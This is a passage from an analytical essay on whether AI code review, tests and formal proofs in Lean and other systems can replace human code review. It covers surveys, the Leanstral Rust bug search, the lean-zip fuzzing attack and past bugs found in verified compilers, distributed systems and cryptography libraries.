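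Agarwal, who also worked on the company study, led an analysis of what practitioners say in public, *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026). The team used a language model to label a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads, then built a causal theory from the results. According to the theory, a heavier load makes reviewers skim, so they miss more and understand less of the code, which makes their next reviews worse. The theory also proposes that AI code looks so clean that reviewers relax. It is based on opinions, and Agarwal and colleagues offer it as a set of hypotheses for others to test.

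They also tried measuring review directly on GitHub, and the results show why a theory might help. The share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to near the rate for human-written ones, about 14%, by early 2026, the opposite of the trend at He and colleagues' company. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether the programmer who launched the agent counts as a reviewer or as the author. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found that most AI-generated pull requests in another GitHub dataset had no review, and that AI agents dominated the reviews that did take place.

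### How well people catch faults

Measuring how often reviewers miss faults requires code with known faults. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 developers whether to accept a suggested code revision, which could be correct or incorrect. The experimenters varied the complexity of the code and whether a label credited a human or an AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label had no detectable effect in this experiment, but developers accepted more of the incorrect revisions when the code was more complex.

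This experiment supports the claim that difficult code causes people to miss faults better than any survey does. But it covers only single revisions, and a reviewer of a whole pull request also has to work out how its many changes fit together. It also provides little evidence about whether AI writes worse code, because it varied only the label.

Expectations influence what reviewers look for. In the eye-tracking experiment *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 12 participants (37.5%) changed their criteria for code labeled as written by a language model. Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logic errors but untidier code, while those who trusted it less expected the logic to be wrong.

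### What review is for

In Bacchelli and Bird's 2013 study of Microsoft, *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review*, programmers and managers said that the main purpose of review was to find defects. But when Bacchelli and Bird sorted 570 review comments by subject, only 14% were about defects, mostly small errors of logic. Another 29% suggested improvements to code that already worked, such as making it easier to read. Many of the rest were questions and discussion that helped people understand the change.

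Counting comments understates the value of finding defects, since one comment that stops a data leak matters more than fifty about variable names. Bavota and Russo (2015) cite earlier research in which components with a high share of reviewed changes needed fewer fixes after release. Still, even a perfect proof of correctness would not address most of what reviewers write about.

| Purpose of review | What a proof could do |
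|---|---|
| Finding functional defects | Rule them out, for the properties in the specification |
| Improving design and readability | Show that a tidier version behaves the same, but not that it is tidier |
| Deciding whether anyone wants the change | Nothing |
| Spreading knowledge of the code and training juniors | Nothing |
| Sharing responsibility for the code | Nothing, since somebody still has to answer for the specification |

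Newman and colleagues' interviews include a case from the first row. An AI fixed a problem in a mail program but broke the way nearly everyone views their mail, which the team discovered only after merging. A proof that the original problem was gone would still have been valid. To catch the new fault, the specification would also have had to cover the ordinary mail view, which whoever wrote the fix may not have thought about. The survey respondents also saw somewhat more code that reimplements something the project already has, and such code can still satisfy its specification.

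Reviewers are already moving away from detailed checking. In the same survey, 71% said they now concentrate more on matters such as design and intent, and 56% said they put more effort into checking that a change solves the right problem. Proofs would mainly relieve them of work they are already giving up. The benefits of review to the people involved seem harder to keep. Some 62% agreed that review now feels less like an opportunity for mentoring, and one interviewee felt like "just a pass through" between the reviewer's comments and the author's language model.

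### AI reviewers

Companies have adopted AI review faster than any other substitute for human review. Abenhaïm describes a Cloudflare system that has run seven specialised reviewing agents over more than 48,000 proposed changes. At He and colleagues' company, AI was reviewing more pull requests than people were within months of the new target.

An AI reviewer needs no formal specification and can comment on design as well as correctness, but how much it catches varies widely. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) reports small experiments, each using five Python functions with one planted bug apiece. Detection ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the model and on how much specialist knowledge the bug required. One function interpolated rates by the wrong method, but nothing in the code showed which method its owner wanted. In all five runs, the reviewing model flagged an assumption about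 sorting and then judged the code correct.

A reviewer can also notice a defect and still accept the patch. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026), Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models reviewed patches that looked right but were wrong. At one setting, the Haiku model accepted 28 wrong patches, even though its reviews named the defect in 16 of them. It may have interpreted the request as not requiring the behavior that the patch got wrong. Without a specification, any reviewer, human or AI, has to guess what people want.

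*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations. According to Farrag's summary, AI reviewers made many more suggestions than people, but developers adopted a smaller share of them. Over half of the rejected suggestions were either factually wrong or replaced by a developer's own solution. Somebody has to read all these suggestions, which may partly explain why Newman and colleagues found no link between using AI for review and having less trouble keeping up. Those who used it reported slightly more trouble, perhaps because overloaded people are most likely to try it. Most respondents still thought AI had made their reviews better and faster.

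*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) warns that an AI author and an AI reviewer may share blind spots if they rely on related models or training data, though its dataset couldn't test this. Lean's kernel avoids this problem because it isn't a language model.

### Tests

Good tests can replace much of the reading of code when they already exist. Abenhaïm's example is Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which up to 64 Claude agents translated from the language Zig into Rust in 11 days. They produced over a million lines, far more than anyone could review closely in that time. But the old program had already defined what the new one should do, and Bun had a test suite with a million checks that didn't depend on the language of the code. Agents also reviewed every change, and the new version passed the tests and went into use.

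New features have no such history, and an AI that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both. Practitioners seem aware of this. The 239 surveyed by Rahman and colleagues relied less on test coverage when approving AI-written pull requests than human-written ones. For AI-written code, 55.2% counted their own reasoning through the critical cases as sufficient evidence, compared with 28.5% for human-written code.

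*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked practitioners how willing they were to accept, without further explanation, changes that had passed all automatic checks. For each of eight kinds of change, more respondents rated the AI-written version lower than rated it higher. The gap was widest for refactors, which rearrange code without changing what it does, with 146 respondents rating the AI version lower and 21 rating it higher. The wording and order of the questions probably exaggerated the difference. Still, a proof would be unusually convenient for a refactor because the old code can serve as the specification, just as `isort` could for a faster sort.

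### A change to 189 files that nobody reviewed

Abenhaïm tried something else, which was to have an AI agent audit its own work repeatedly against a written specification. The program was a coding assistant of 717,725 lines that he had developed alone. Its code assumed throughout that the panel showing an AI's answer stayed open until the answer was complete. He wanted users to be able to close the panel, reopen it later and find the answer still arriving, with nothing lost or repeated. The work went like this:

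1. Abenhaïm described what he wanted in ordinary language, and the agent, running OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, wrote a specification covering 110 files.
2. In 14 sessions, the agent compared the specification with the existing code and made about 85 corrections. The plan grew to 160 files. The last session found nothing to correct, so Abenhaïm froze the document.
3. The agent wrote the code in under two and a half hours, then fixed the errors that the compiler and the unit tests reported.
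4. In 17 further sessions, the agent compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped after two sessions in a row found nothing.

Nobody ran the program until then. It worked, both then and in about thirty later sessions. The existing tests showed no regressions. The change touched 189 files, took three days and cost $2,430 in model use. Nobody read the code, and Abenhaïm only skimmed the specification.

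He calls the document a formal specification, but it is 55 pages of prose, so checking the code against it means having a model read both. In 17 successive audits of the code, the agent made 10, 12, 9, 21, 2, 7, 8, 13, 6, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 10, 0 and 0 corrections. The fifth audit led to only 2, but the next three led to 28, and the two audits with none came right after one with 10. Some of the later defects may have come from earlier corrections, but these counts give little reason to think a program is free of faults when an audit finds none. Each audit was also a fresh session of the same agent, which could have missed the same kinds of fault every time.

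Thirty sessions of use are also a weak test for this kind of change, because the most likely faults depend on exactly when a panel closes. A fault that independently affected one session in a hundred would have about a 74% chance (0.99³⁰) of not appearing in thirty sessions. Abenhaïm acknowledges that his evidence doesn't rule out hidden defects, that this is a single case with no comparison, and that his company sells the agent. His result shows that a large unreviewed change can work well enough to release, but not how often one would.

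The central requirement is that a reopened panel should show exactly what it would have shown had it never closed. This would suit a formal specification fairly well, because it can be stated in one sentence and a theorem could cover every order in which the panel might close, reopen and receive text. Proving the theorem would require a mathematical model of the program's two processes and the messages between them, and someone would have to check that the model matched the real software.

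## Leanstral's search for bugs in 57 Rust repositories

Most existing software has no formal specification. In July 2026, Mistral AI described a search for bugs in 57 Rust repositories of this kind. Leanstral 1.5 guessed what the code was meant to do, wrote its guesses as Lean theorems and tried to prove or disprove them. It flagged 47 properties that the code violated. Eleven of these pointed to genuine bugs, five of which had not been reported on GitHub before.

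### How Aeneas turns Rust into Lean

Lean can't be used to reason about Rust code directly, so the search began with Aeneas, a translator that Son Ho, Jonathan Protzenko and Aymeric Fromherz developed. According to Lean's page on the tool, they first presented it in 2022 and aimed to remove reasoning about memory from many proofs about Rust programs.

Memory makes proofs hard because, in many languages, several parts of a program can change the same piece of data. A proof about one part then has to allow for what all the others might do. Rust restricts this. Each value has one owner, and other code can only borrow it. Many borrowers may read a value at once, or a single borrower may change it, but not both. While a function has borrowed a value in order to change it, no other code can use that value, so the function might as well take the old value and return a new one. Aeneas makes exactly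 this replacement. Here is a small Rust function, followed by its translation in slightly simplified notation:

```rust
fn bump(x: &mut u64) { *x += 1 }
```

```lean
def bump (x : U64) : Result U64 := x + 1
```

The Rust function changes a number in place, while its Lean translation takes a number and returns the next one. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) describes the translation in two stages. A program called Charon first extracts the code from an intermediate form inside the Rust compiler, and Aeneas then turns every borrow into an ordinary value.

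The word `Result` is there because a Rust function doesn't always return a value. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) lists three outcomes for a translated function: `ok` with a value, `fail` if the program would panic (stop with an error), and `div` if it would run forever. `bump` gives `fail` when `x` is the largest 64-bit number.

The properties and proofs go in separate Lean files, so nobody has to add anything to the Rust code. Mistral could therefore try repositories whose authors had never considered verification.

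### Four attempts to prove, four to disprove

Once Aeneas had translated the code, the search had three steps:

1. Leanstral inferred from the code what its author intended, and wrote properties that the code should satisfy.
2. It made up to four attempts to prove each property.
3. If all four failed, it made up to four attempts to prove the negation, meaning that the property is false.

A typical property begins "for every input". Its negation is that at least one input breaks the property, and the simplest way to prove that is to name such an input. For example, the property "`bump` always returns a value" is false because `bump` returns no value for the largest 64-bit number.

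Lean's kernel checks the disproofs as strictly as the proofs, so each of the 47 violations is proven for the translated code. If all eight attempts fail, the property stays undecided. It may be true but hard to prove, or false for some input that Leanstral didn't find.

### Why most of the violations weren't bugs

Mistral doesn't explain what was wrong with the other 36 violations. Leanstral may have generated properties that the code was never meant to satisfy. Suppose a function cuts a headline to ten characters and adds three dots. A model might generate the property that the result is never longer than ten characters, and Lean would accept a proof that the function violates this property. But the programmer may have meant the limit to apply only to the headline text, not the dots, in which case the code is correct.

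The input that breaks a property may also never occur. A function that averages a list by dividing the total by the number of items will fail on an empty list, but this can't happen if the rest of the program calls the function only after checking that the list isn't empty. The property needed that condition as a precondition, which the model would have found only by reading the code that calls the function.

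Lean can't separate these cases from real bugs, because both come with valid proofs. Somebody who understood the code had to sort the 47 violations, and for each one that pointed to a real bug there were more than three false alarms. This was probably still much less work than reading 57 repositories. A violated property is usually a short statement, and if the disproof names an input, a programmer can run the original Rust code on it. Mistral doesn't say how long the sorting took, or whether the repositories' maintainers agreed with the results.

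### The bug in varinteger

Mistral describes only one of the bugs, which is in varinteger, a small library that stores whole numbers in a variable number of bytes. Each byte holds seven bits of the number, so numbers up to 127 fit in one byte and the largest 64-bit numbers need ten. Even a small negative number would take ten bytes in this format, because a computer stores −1, for example, as 64 ones.

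Zigzag encoding solves this by counting outwards from zero, alternating between negative and positive numbers. The documentation of another Rust library, on Docs.rs, gives the same correspondence:

| Signed number | Encoded as |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| −2 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 |
| −2⁶³, the smallest signed 64-bit number | 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest unsigned one |

To decode an even number, you halve it. To decode an odd number v, you calculate −(v + 1)/2, so 3 becomes −2. The largest unsigned 64-bit number, 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, is odd and correctly decodes to −9,223,372,036,854,775,808.

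The bug occurs because varinteger's decoding function, `sign`, computes `value + 1` as a 64-bit number. For the largest value the sum is 2⁶⁴, which needs a 65th bit. In debug mode, which programmers use during development, the overflow crashes the program. In release mode, which they normally use for the finished product, Rust by default drops the extra bit and continues with 0. Mistral quotes only the addition, but if the rest of `sign` follows the usual formula, the function returns −0/2, which is 0. A program could then read 0, without any error, where another program had written the most negative 64-bit integer.

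The decoder in the integer-encoding library, in source code that Materialize hosts, avoids the addition. It shifts the number right by one bit and then, if the original number was odd, flips every bit. For the largest value, the shift gives a zero followed by 63 ones, and the flip turns this into a one followed by 63 zeros, which is how a computer stores −2⁶³.

Unlike some of the violations, this one involves an input that can occur. Docs.rs' *Crate varinteger* lists a public function, `signed_decode`, that reads a signed number from a series of bytes, so a file or network message with the right ten bytes would presumably trigger the bug. Few people are likely to run into it, though. Lib.rs' *varinteger* lists the library at 94 lines, with its latest release in July 2018 and about 2,000 downloads a month. A competent reviewer could read all of it in a few minutes. The bug probably lasted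 because hardly anyone looked, not because AI was producing code faster than people could read it.

### Whether tests would have caught it

Mistral says that testing and fuzzing would typically miss this case. That is true of a fuzzer that picks 64-bit numbers at random. At a million tests a second, it would need about 585,000 years on average to hit the one number that fails. But arithmetic tends to go wrong at the largest and smallest values, so tools that generate tests usually try those deliberately.

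Trail of Bits' *Detect Go’s silent arithmetic bugs with go-panikint* (2025) describes how fuzzing found a very similar bug in the Cosmos SDK, a toolkit for building blockchains. A query added two 64-bit numbers and, when the sum was too large, returned an empty list instead of the expected validators. Go programs normally let such sums wrap around without warning, so Trail of Bits used a tool that makes the program crash on overflow, which a fuzzer can detect. Rust's debug mode already includes this check.

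The varinteger bug is also weak evidence of how well Leanstral infers intentions, because hardly anyone wants a decoder to crash. *Kani* presents a tool that automatically checks Rust programs for a fixed set of safety faults, without a description of what the program is for. When engineers on industrial projects added contracts stating what functions should do, the tool also checked whether the results were right, which uncovered six previously unknown bugs. A bug that produced a wrong result without an overflow or crash would have demonstrated Leanstral's approach better. Some of the other new bugs may be of this kind, but Mistral gives no details of them.

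### The counts that Mistral left out

Mistral reports 57 repositories, 47 violations, 11 violations that pointed to genuine bugs and 5 new bugs, but not how many properties Leanstral wrote, proved or left undecided. These figures would fit a total of 500 properties with 450 proved and only three undecided, but they would also fit 5,000 with 500 proved and nearly 4,500 undecided.

A large undecided share wouldn't be surprising, since EasyProver left nearly half of the statements unproved when Ganguly and colleagues tested it on translated Rust. Mistral's search found no genuine bugs in at least 46 of the 57 repositories, if each bug belongs to a single repository. But we can't treat this as evidence that their code is correct without knowing what Leanstral proved about them.

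The number of bugs the search missed is also unknown. Six of the eleven genuine cases were already reported on GitHub, which shows that the method can find bugs people care enough about to report. How good that result is depends on the total number of known bugs, since finding six out of eight would be much better than finding six out of two hundred. Leanstral may also have seen some of the reports in training.

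In March, Mistral AI promised a technical report on how it trained Leanstral, but it doesn't appear to have published one. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, which describes a large effort using Kani and other tools, is more informative. It reports that one tool automatically generated 16,748 proof harnesses, small programs that each set up a function for checking, and that Kani verified 11,970 of them, leaving about 29% unverified.

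### What the translation leaves out

Aeneas handles a subset of safe Rust, the part of the language in which the compiler enforces the rules about borrowing. Its developers are still working on support for two important kinds of code:

- unsafe code, in which the programmer takes over some of the compiler's checks, often for speed or to communicate with hardware;
- concurrent code, in which several parts of a program run at the same time.

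Some ordinary code is excluded too. Aeneas doesn't yet support returning from a function from inside nested loops, or jumping from an inner loop to the next iteration of an outer one. Runtime Verification's *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* mentions difficulties with some forms of dynamic dispatch, where the program chooses which version of a function to call as it runs.

These gaps matter for a bug search because memory corruption in Rust usually involves unsafe code, and bugs that depend on timing need concurrency. Leanstral could not have found either kind through Aeneas. The Rust standard library project did cover unsafe code, with 4,645 automatic harnesses for unsafe functions. Mistral doesn't say how much of the code in its 57 repositories Aeneas could translate.

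For the code that Aeneas does translate, the trusted base also includes Charon and Aeneas. Klaus and colleagues note that Aeneas also assumes that the guarantees of Rust's borrow checker hold. A mistake in any of these could produce a Lean program that behaves differently from the Rust one, and the kernel wouldn't detect it. Ganguly and colleagues looked for such mistakes by running both versions on the same inputs and comparing the results. Matching results are good evidence that a translation is faithful, but they cover only the inputs tested.

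A faulty translation does less harm in a bug search than in a proof of correctness. If it makes Leanstral report a bug that isn't there, running the Rust program on the reported input will usually reveal the error. Nobody has a particular reason to recheck a function that Leanstral has proved correct, so a translation error that hides a bug is more likely to go unnoticed.

### When the model guesses what the code is for

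In March, Mistral envisioned that people would state what they wanted and machines would do the rest. In the July experiment, Leanstral instead inferred the intended behavior from the same code it was checking, without anyone stating it in advance.

A mistake in the code can become part of the specification. Suppose a shop wants to give free delivery on orders of 50 euros or more, but a programmer writes the condition as "more than 50". A model that reads only the code will probably conclude that the shop should charge for delivery on an order of exactly 50 euros. It can then write a valid proof that the program does this.

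A bug can also show up as a conflict between what the code does and a function's name, a comment or a well-known standard. Two functions can conflict with each other too, as when decoding an encoded number doesn't return the original. Zigzag encoding is an easy case because its definition is public and the same everywhere. The method should work best on bugs that create such conflicts, and worst on bugs that break rules the person who asked for the program never wrote down.

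Ganguly and colleagues had a separate agent write each statement before the prover saw it, so the prover couldn't choose something easier to prove. But an agent that infers the program's purpose from faulty code will still write a faulty specification, whichever model writes the proof.

Klaus and colleagues used the same translator and two AI provers on cryptographic programs in Rust, but took their specifications from outside the code. These came from ArkLib and CompPoly, libraries of formal mathematics that define what the cryptography should compute. If the Rust code departs from the mathematics, the proof can't be completed, even if the code looks consistent. Few ordinary programs have such a definition. For the rest, a guessed property is useful as a question for the code's owner, who may know the answer immediately. Unless the owner confirms the property, a proof of it doesn't justify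 skipping review.

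## Bugs found in lean-zip and earlier verified programs

Unlike the Rust libraries that Leanstral searched, which had no specifications, lean-zip was developed along with theorems about it. AI agents wrote it in early 2026 as a Lean version of zlib, a C compression library used in a great many programs. In a talk in March, Leonardo de Moura summed up the result as "Not tested. Proved. For every possible input." In April, Kiran Gopinathan had another AI agent attack lean-zip, and published the results under the title *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. Researchers had attacked verified programs before, and the places where they found bugs, or looked hard and found none, are evidence of which code people can stop reading.

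### The round-trip theorem

The theorem that de Moura shows in his slides is short. With simpler names, it reads:

```lean
theorem round_trip (input : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) (small : input.size < 1024 ^ 3) :
    decompressSingle (compress input level) = .ok input
```

The theorem means that if you compress any data smaller than 1024³ bytes (about 1.07 billion) at any level and decompress the result, you get the original data back. The `.ok` means that the decompressor succeeds instead of reporting an error. "Every possible input" is a slight exaggeration, since the theorem doesn't apply to files of that size or larger.

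Nobody needs to understand compression to read this specification, which is a great advantage. But it asks for less than it seems to. This pair of functions satisfies it too:

```lean
def compress (data : ByteArray) (level : UInt8) : ByteArray := data
def decompressSingle (data : ByteArray) : Except String ByteArray := .ok data
```

Neither function does anything, so the data come back unchanged. The theorem doesn't require the compressed version to be smaller. It couldn't require this for every input, because there are 2ⁿ files of n bits but only 2ⁿ − 1 shorter ones. A compressor that shrank all of them would turn at least two files into the same output, and no decompressor could then recover both. A realistic specification might instead limit how much the output can grow, or require good compression on highly repetitive data.

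The theorem doesn't bound running time or memory use either. The README for kim-em's *lean-zip* warns that the library doesn't limit output when it decompresses a stream piece by piece. A small malicious file could expand until it fills the memory, so the calling program has to track the output size.

Another gap is that the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, though Gopinathan describes decompression as exactly the inverse of compression. Many different compressed files can expand to the same data, and most of the files a decompressor receives come from other programs. To cover those, a theorem would have to refer to DEFLATE, the published standard for the compressed data inside zlib, gzip and most ZIP files.

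According to Gopinathan, lean-zip's proofs also cover DEFLATE, the Huffman codes it uses (which give common symbols shorter codes) and checksums. But the post quotes only the round-trip theorem and the README lists no theorems, so neither shows how closely the proofs follow the standard. De Moura's other evidence is that the Lean version passed zlib's test suite. Tests of that kind would expose the do-nothing pair, because its output isn't valid zlib data.

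The main product of Senjak's doctoral thesis (2018) was a formal version of the DEFLATE standard itself, written in the proof assistant Coq (since renamed Rocq), which Senjak tested thoroughly. The thesis also contains a compression algorithm with a round-trip proof, apparently the first. Senjak had difficulty with its memory use and running time, neither of which a round-trip theorem covers.

### A hundred million runs

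Before the attack, Gopinathan removed lean-zip's theorems, specifications and documentation, along with its links to the original C library, and gave the rest to a Claude agent. Gopinathan hid the proofs because an agent might give up early if it knew the code was verified.

Claude ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They tested how the library extracts ZIP, tar and compressed tar archives, decompresses gzip and raw DEFLATE data, and compresses data. Claude also wrote 48 malicious files modelled on known vulnerabilities in zlib, and used tools that detect invalid memory access. The fuzzers ran the code 105,823,818 times and found four inputs that crashed it. Gopinathan describes two bugs.

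Both bugs start from the same mistake. A ZIP archive records the size of each compressed item, and lean-zip's archive parser called Lean's runtime to read that many bytes without checking whether the file contained them. A 156-byte file can record a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes). lean-zip then tried to reserve that much memory and crashed, whereas the ordinary `unzip` program checks the recorded size first. This is a denial-of-service vulnerability, because anyone who could submit a file to a service built on lean-zip could stop the service.

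A claimed size close to 2⁶⁴ caused a worse problem, a buffer overflow, which attackers can sometimes use to take control of a program. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves n + 24, because each array has a 24-byte header, and it calculates this sum as a 64-bit number. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the sum should be 2⁶⁴ + 23, but the top bit doesn't fit and the result is 23. The runtime reserved 23 bytes and began copying the rest of the file into them, overwriting whatever came next in memory. This is the same mistake as in varinteger, except that 24 values of n trigger it instead of one.

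This bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to then. Gopinathan reproduced it in five lines of Lean unrelated to compression, and later added that a fix was awaiting approval. Checking the claimed size against the file would have protected lean-zip from both bugs, but other Lean programs would still have needed the runtime fix.

Claude found no memory faults in the code that the proofs covered. This is limited evidence for the theorem's value, because Lean's type system prevents most memory faults whether or not anyone proves anything about the program. Claude credited the type system in its report. Even the archive parser, which had no theorems, had only one fault, which was requesting too much memory. The fuzzers tested for crashes and memory errors, so they could easily miss a decompressor that silently returned the wrong bytes, which is the error the round-trip theorem rules out.

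Bugs in zlib, the original C library, give some idea of how much using Lean helps. zlib's *A Massively Spiffy Yet Delicately Unobtrusive Compression Library* lists security fixes from 2026, including one for a function that could write up to 8 MB past the end of a 32 KB buffer. The bug was present from version 1.2.8 to 1.3.2. But Gopinathan didn't run the same attack on the C version, so we can't compare how many bugs it would have found in each.

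### The dispute over the title

Some readers objected to the title "Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug" because they thought it implied that Lean had accepted a false proof. The theorem was still true, and Lean's kernel played no part in either bug. One reader compared the title to blaming a test suite for a bug in a file that had no tests. Others defended the title because people run whole programs, and correct compression code doesn't help the victim if an attacker gets in through the runtime.

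Both the title and the announcement it answered misdescribe what Lean had proved. De Moura claims in his slides that AI "proved the code correct" without identifying which code. Someone who took this literally would have had no reason to review the archive parser, which needs review most because it reads untrusted files. Even Gopinathan described the stripped-down library as purely verified code, although it included the parser. A list of which functions had theorems would have prevented both mistakes, and anyone who wants to skip reviewing verified code needs one.

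### A compiler under the same test as its rivals

A better experiment tests verified and unverified programs in the same way. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, did this with Csmith, which generates random C programs, each with only one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and ran the compiled programs. If the results differed, the compilers in the minority were presumably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two leading open-source compilers.

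CompCert was the verified compiler among them. People, not AI, had proved in Coq that its output behaves as the source program should. Csmith found bugs there as well, and the first was in the translation of this function:

```c
int bar (unsigned x) {
  return -1 <= (1 && x);
}
```

The expression `1 && x` is either 0 or 1. Since −1 is smaller than both, the function should always return 1, but CompCert's version returned 0. This bug and five like it were in the unverified front end, which prepares the C source for the later stages.

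Two other bugs concerned the PowerPC processor. CompCert generated an instruction with the number −44,432 in a 16-bit field, which can't hold anything below −32,768. The proof covered this stage, but CompCert's formal description of the processor omitted the limit. The assembler, the program that runs next, rejected the instruction, so the damage was small. Yang and colleagues also found a few crashes.

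Csmith found no bugs in CompCert's middle optimizing stages, which had proofs, although it had found bugs in those stages of every other compiler. Csmith is designed to target these stages, so they were the part it tested hardest. By early 2011, after about six CPU-years of testing, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong output. CompCert performs fewer optimizations than GCC or LLVM and so has fewer opportunities for bugs, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference.

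CompCert's main developer responded partly by also verifying the type conversions that had caused the front-end bugs. Developers can therefore extend a proof to code where testing has revealed a weakness.

### Three distributed systems

In a distributed system, several computers keep copies of the same data and have to agree on them even when messages get lost or machines crash. The protocols for this are hard to implement. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs, in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017). They read the code, tested it with a fuzzer for networks and file systems, and found 16 bugs.

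| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and disk | 11 | A crash at the wrong moment destroys saved data |
| Verification tools | 3 | The tool reports an incorrect program as verified |
| Specification | 2 | The specification permits a server to execute a request twice |
| Protocols | 0 | |

They spent more than eight months searching and looked specifically for mistakes in the protocols. Most of the shim-layer bugs came from wrong assumptions about the outside world. For example, Verdi was written as if a request would always arrive in one piece, and it crashed when one didn't. Verdi also erased its old snapshot of the data before safely writing the new one, so a server crash in between would lose the data.

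One bug in the shim-layer group involved code that did come from a proof. When one Verdi server fell more than 500,000 requests behind the others, a function listing the missing requests ran out of stack memory, the space a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls. The proof established what the function returns, but not that the computer has enough memory to finish, and lean-zip's theorem has the same limitation.

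To demonstrate a gap in IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the server no longer recognised duplicate requests. The altered program still passed verification. In a real application, a payment could then go through twice because the network delivered the request twice. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and that their definition of correctness didn't require the server to recognise duplicates, and they added a comment to the code explaining this. To find such gaps, Fonseca and colleagues built a tool that inserts bugs automatically, as Hickey's does.

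The other specification bug was in a test program for Chapar. The program was meant to confirm that anyone who could see a post could also see the photo uploaded before it. Instead, it checked again that the post existed, so the check could never fail.

These results are fairly encouraging for anyone who hopes to review less code. The bugs were concentrated in interface components that typically contained only a few hundred lines, while the verified systems had between 20,000 and 54,000, so a reviewer with limited time would know where to start. Fonseca and colleagues' testing toolkit, which focuses on these components, could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. They didn't look for faults in the operating system, the core of the proof checker or the hardware, so their count doesn't include any bugs there.

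Fonseca and colleagues contrast the clean protocols with those in unverified distributed systems, where even mature systems have many known protocol bugs. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, argued that they should instead ask which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. The criticism is fair because the developers might also have removed most protocol bugs by spending the same years on testing. It also applies to CompCert. The criticism would be weaker if AI made proofs much easier to produce, because a team would no longer have to give up much testing to write them.

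### Proofs that nobody ran

A proof checker had at least checked the proofs of CompCert and the distributed systems, but it had not checked everything in libcrux, a Rust cryptography library that its maker, Cryspen, partly verifies with the proof system F\*. According to Symbolic Software's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), Cryspen advertised libcrux as offering "the highest level of assurance".

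*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) lists 13 faults in libcrux and a related library, hpke-rs. Nine were in unverified code. One of these caused real decryption failures in the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. Another was a 32-bit counter that silently returned to zero in Rust's release mode, so hpke-rs could reuse numbers that must never repeat and an attacker could then forge messages.

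Karthikeyan Bhargavan, a co-founder of Cryspen, replied in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* (2026), when the list was still shorter. He acknowledged bugs in unverified parts of the library but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". He added that manual review and testing are as essential for verified libraries as for others.

He also described nine years of experience with HACL\*, an earlier verified library now in Firefox and Linux. Its verified source generates about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code, accompanied by 1,800 lines of unverified C. Users most often found bugs in the unverified C, especially on types of computer that the developers hadn't tested. The developers also found errors in the specifications twice. The unverified C, which still needed close reading, was about 1.3% as long as the generated code, but people also had to read the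 specifications and the code that connects the library to other programs.

Kobeissi's company, Symbolic Software, which sells audits of cryptographic software, took up the challenge. Its *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* (2026) ("CE Labs" is Cryspen) reports three faults in the specification and proofs of ML-KEM, a standard for agreeing on secret keys designed to resist quantum computers.

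One of the three is a mistake in rounding. ML-KEM works with whole numbers from 0 to 3,328 and sometimes compresses them to d bits. To decompress a number y, the standard multiplies it by 3,329, divides by 2ᵈ and rounds to the nearest whole number. The usual way to do this is to add half the divisor before dividing and then round down:

- The standard requires ⌊(3329 · y + 2ᵈ⁻¹) / 2ᵈ⌋.
- Cryspen's specification had ⌊(3329 · y + 1664) / 2ᵈ⌋.

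The number 1,664 is half of 3,329, rounded down, and belongs in the compression formula, where 3,329 is the divisor. With d = 1 and y = 0, the correct result is 0, but the specification gives 832.

The Rust program used the right formula, so its results differed from the specification's. No valid proof could have shown that the two agreed, and a serious attempt would have exposed the error. Symbolic Software was therefore wrong about this bug when it argued that even complete proofs would only have shown that the implementation matched the wrong definition. The error survived because the build settings made F\* accept the relevant module without checking its proofs, much as Lean accepts `sorry`.

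Another of the three was a lemma, a small supporting theorem, stating that 12-bit numbers always fit into one bit. The default settings skipped its module and others because they were slow to check. Symbolic Software found no automated process in the project that turned these checks on. Yet Cryspen's documentation listed the module as fully verified, and Bhargavan had written that all the code must be reverified before Cryspen accepts any change.

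A mistake is much harder to catch when the program and the specification share it. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) describes such a case among security programs that AI coding agents wrote and proved in Ada/SPARK, a language with built-in support for verification. In the program for FrodoKEM, a method for agreeing on keys, a routine always stored two bits in each coefficient, which is correct for the smallest version of the method but wrong for the larger ones. Every proof succeeded, and the developers discovered the fault only when they ran the larger versions on inputs with known answers.

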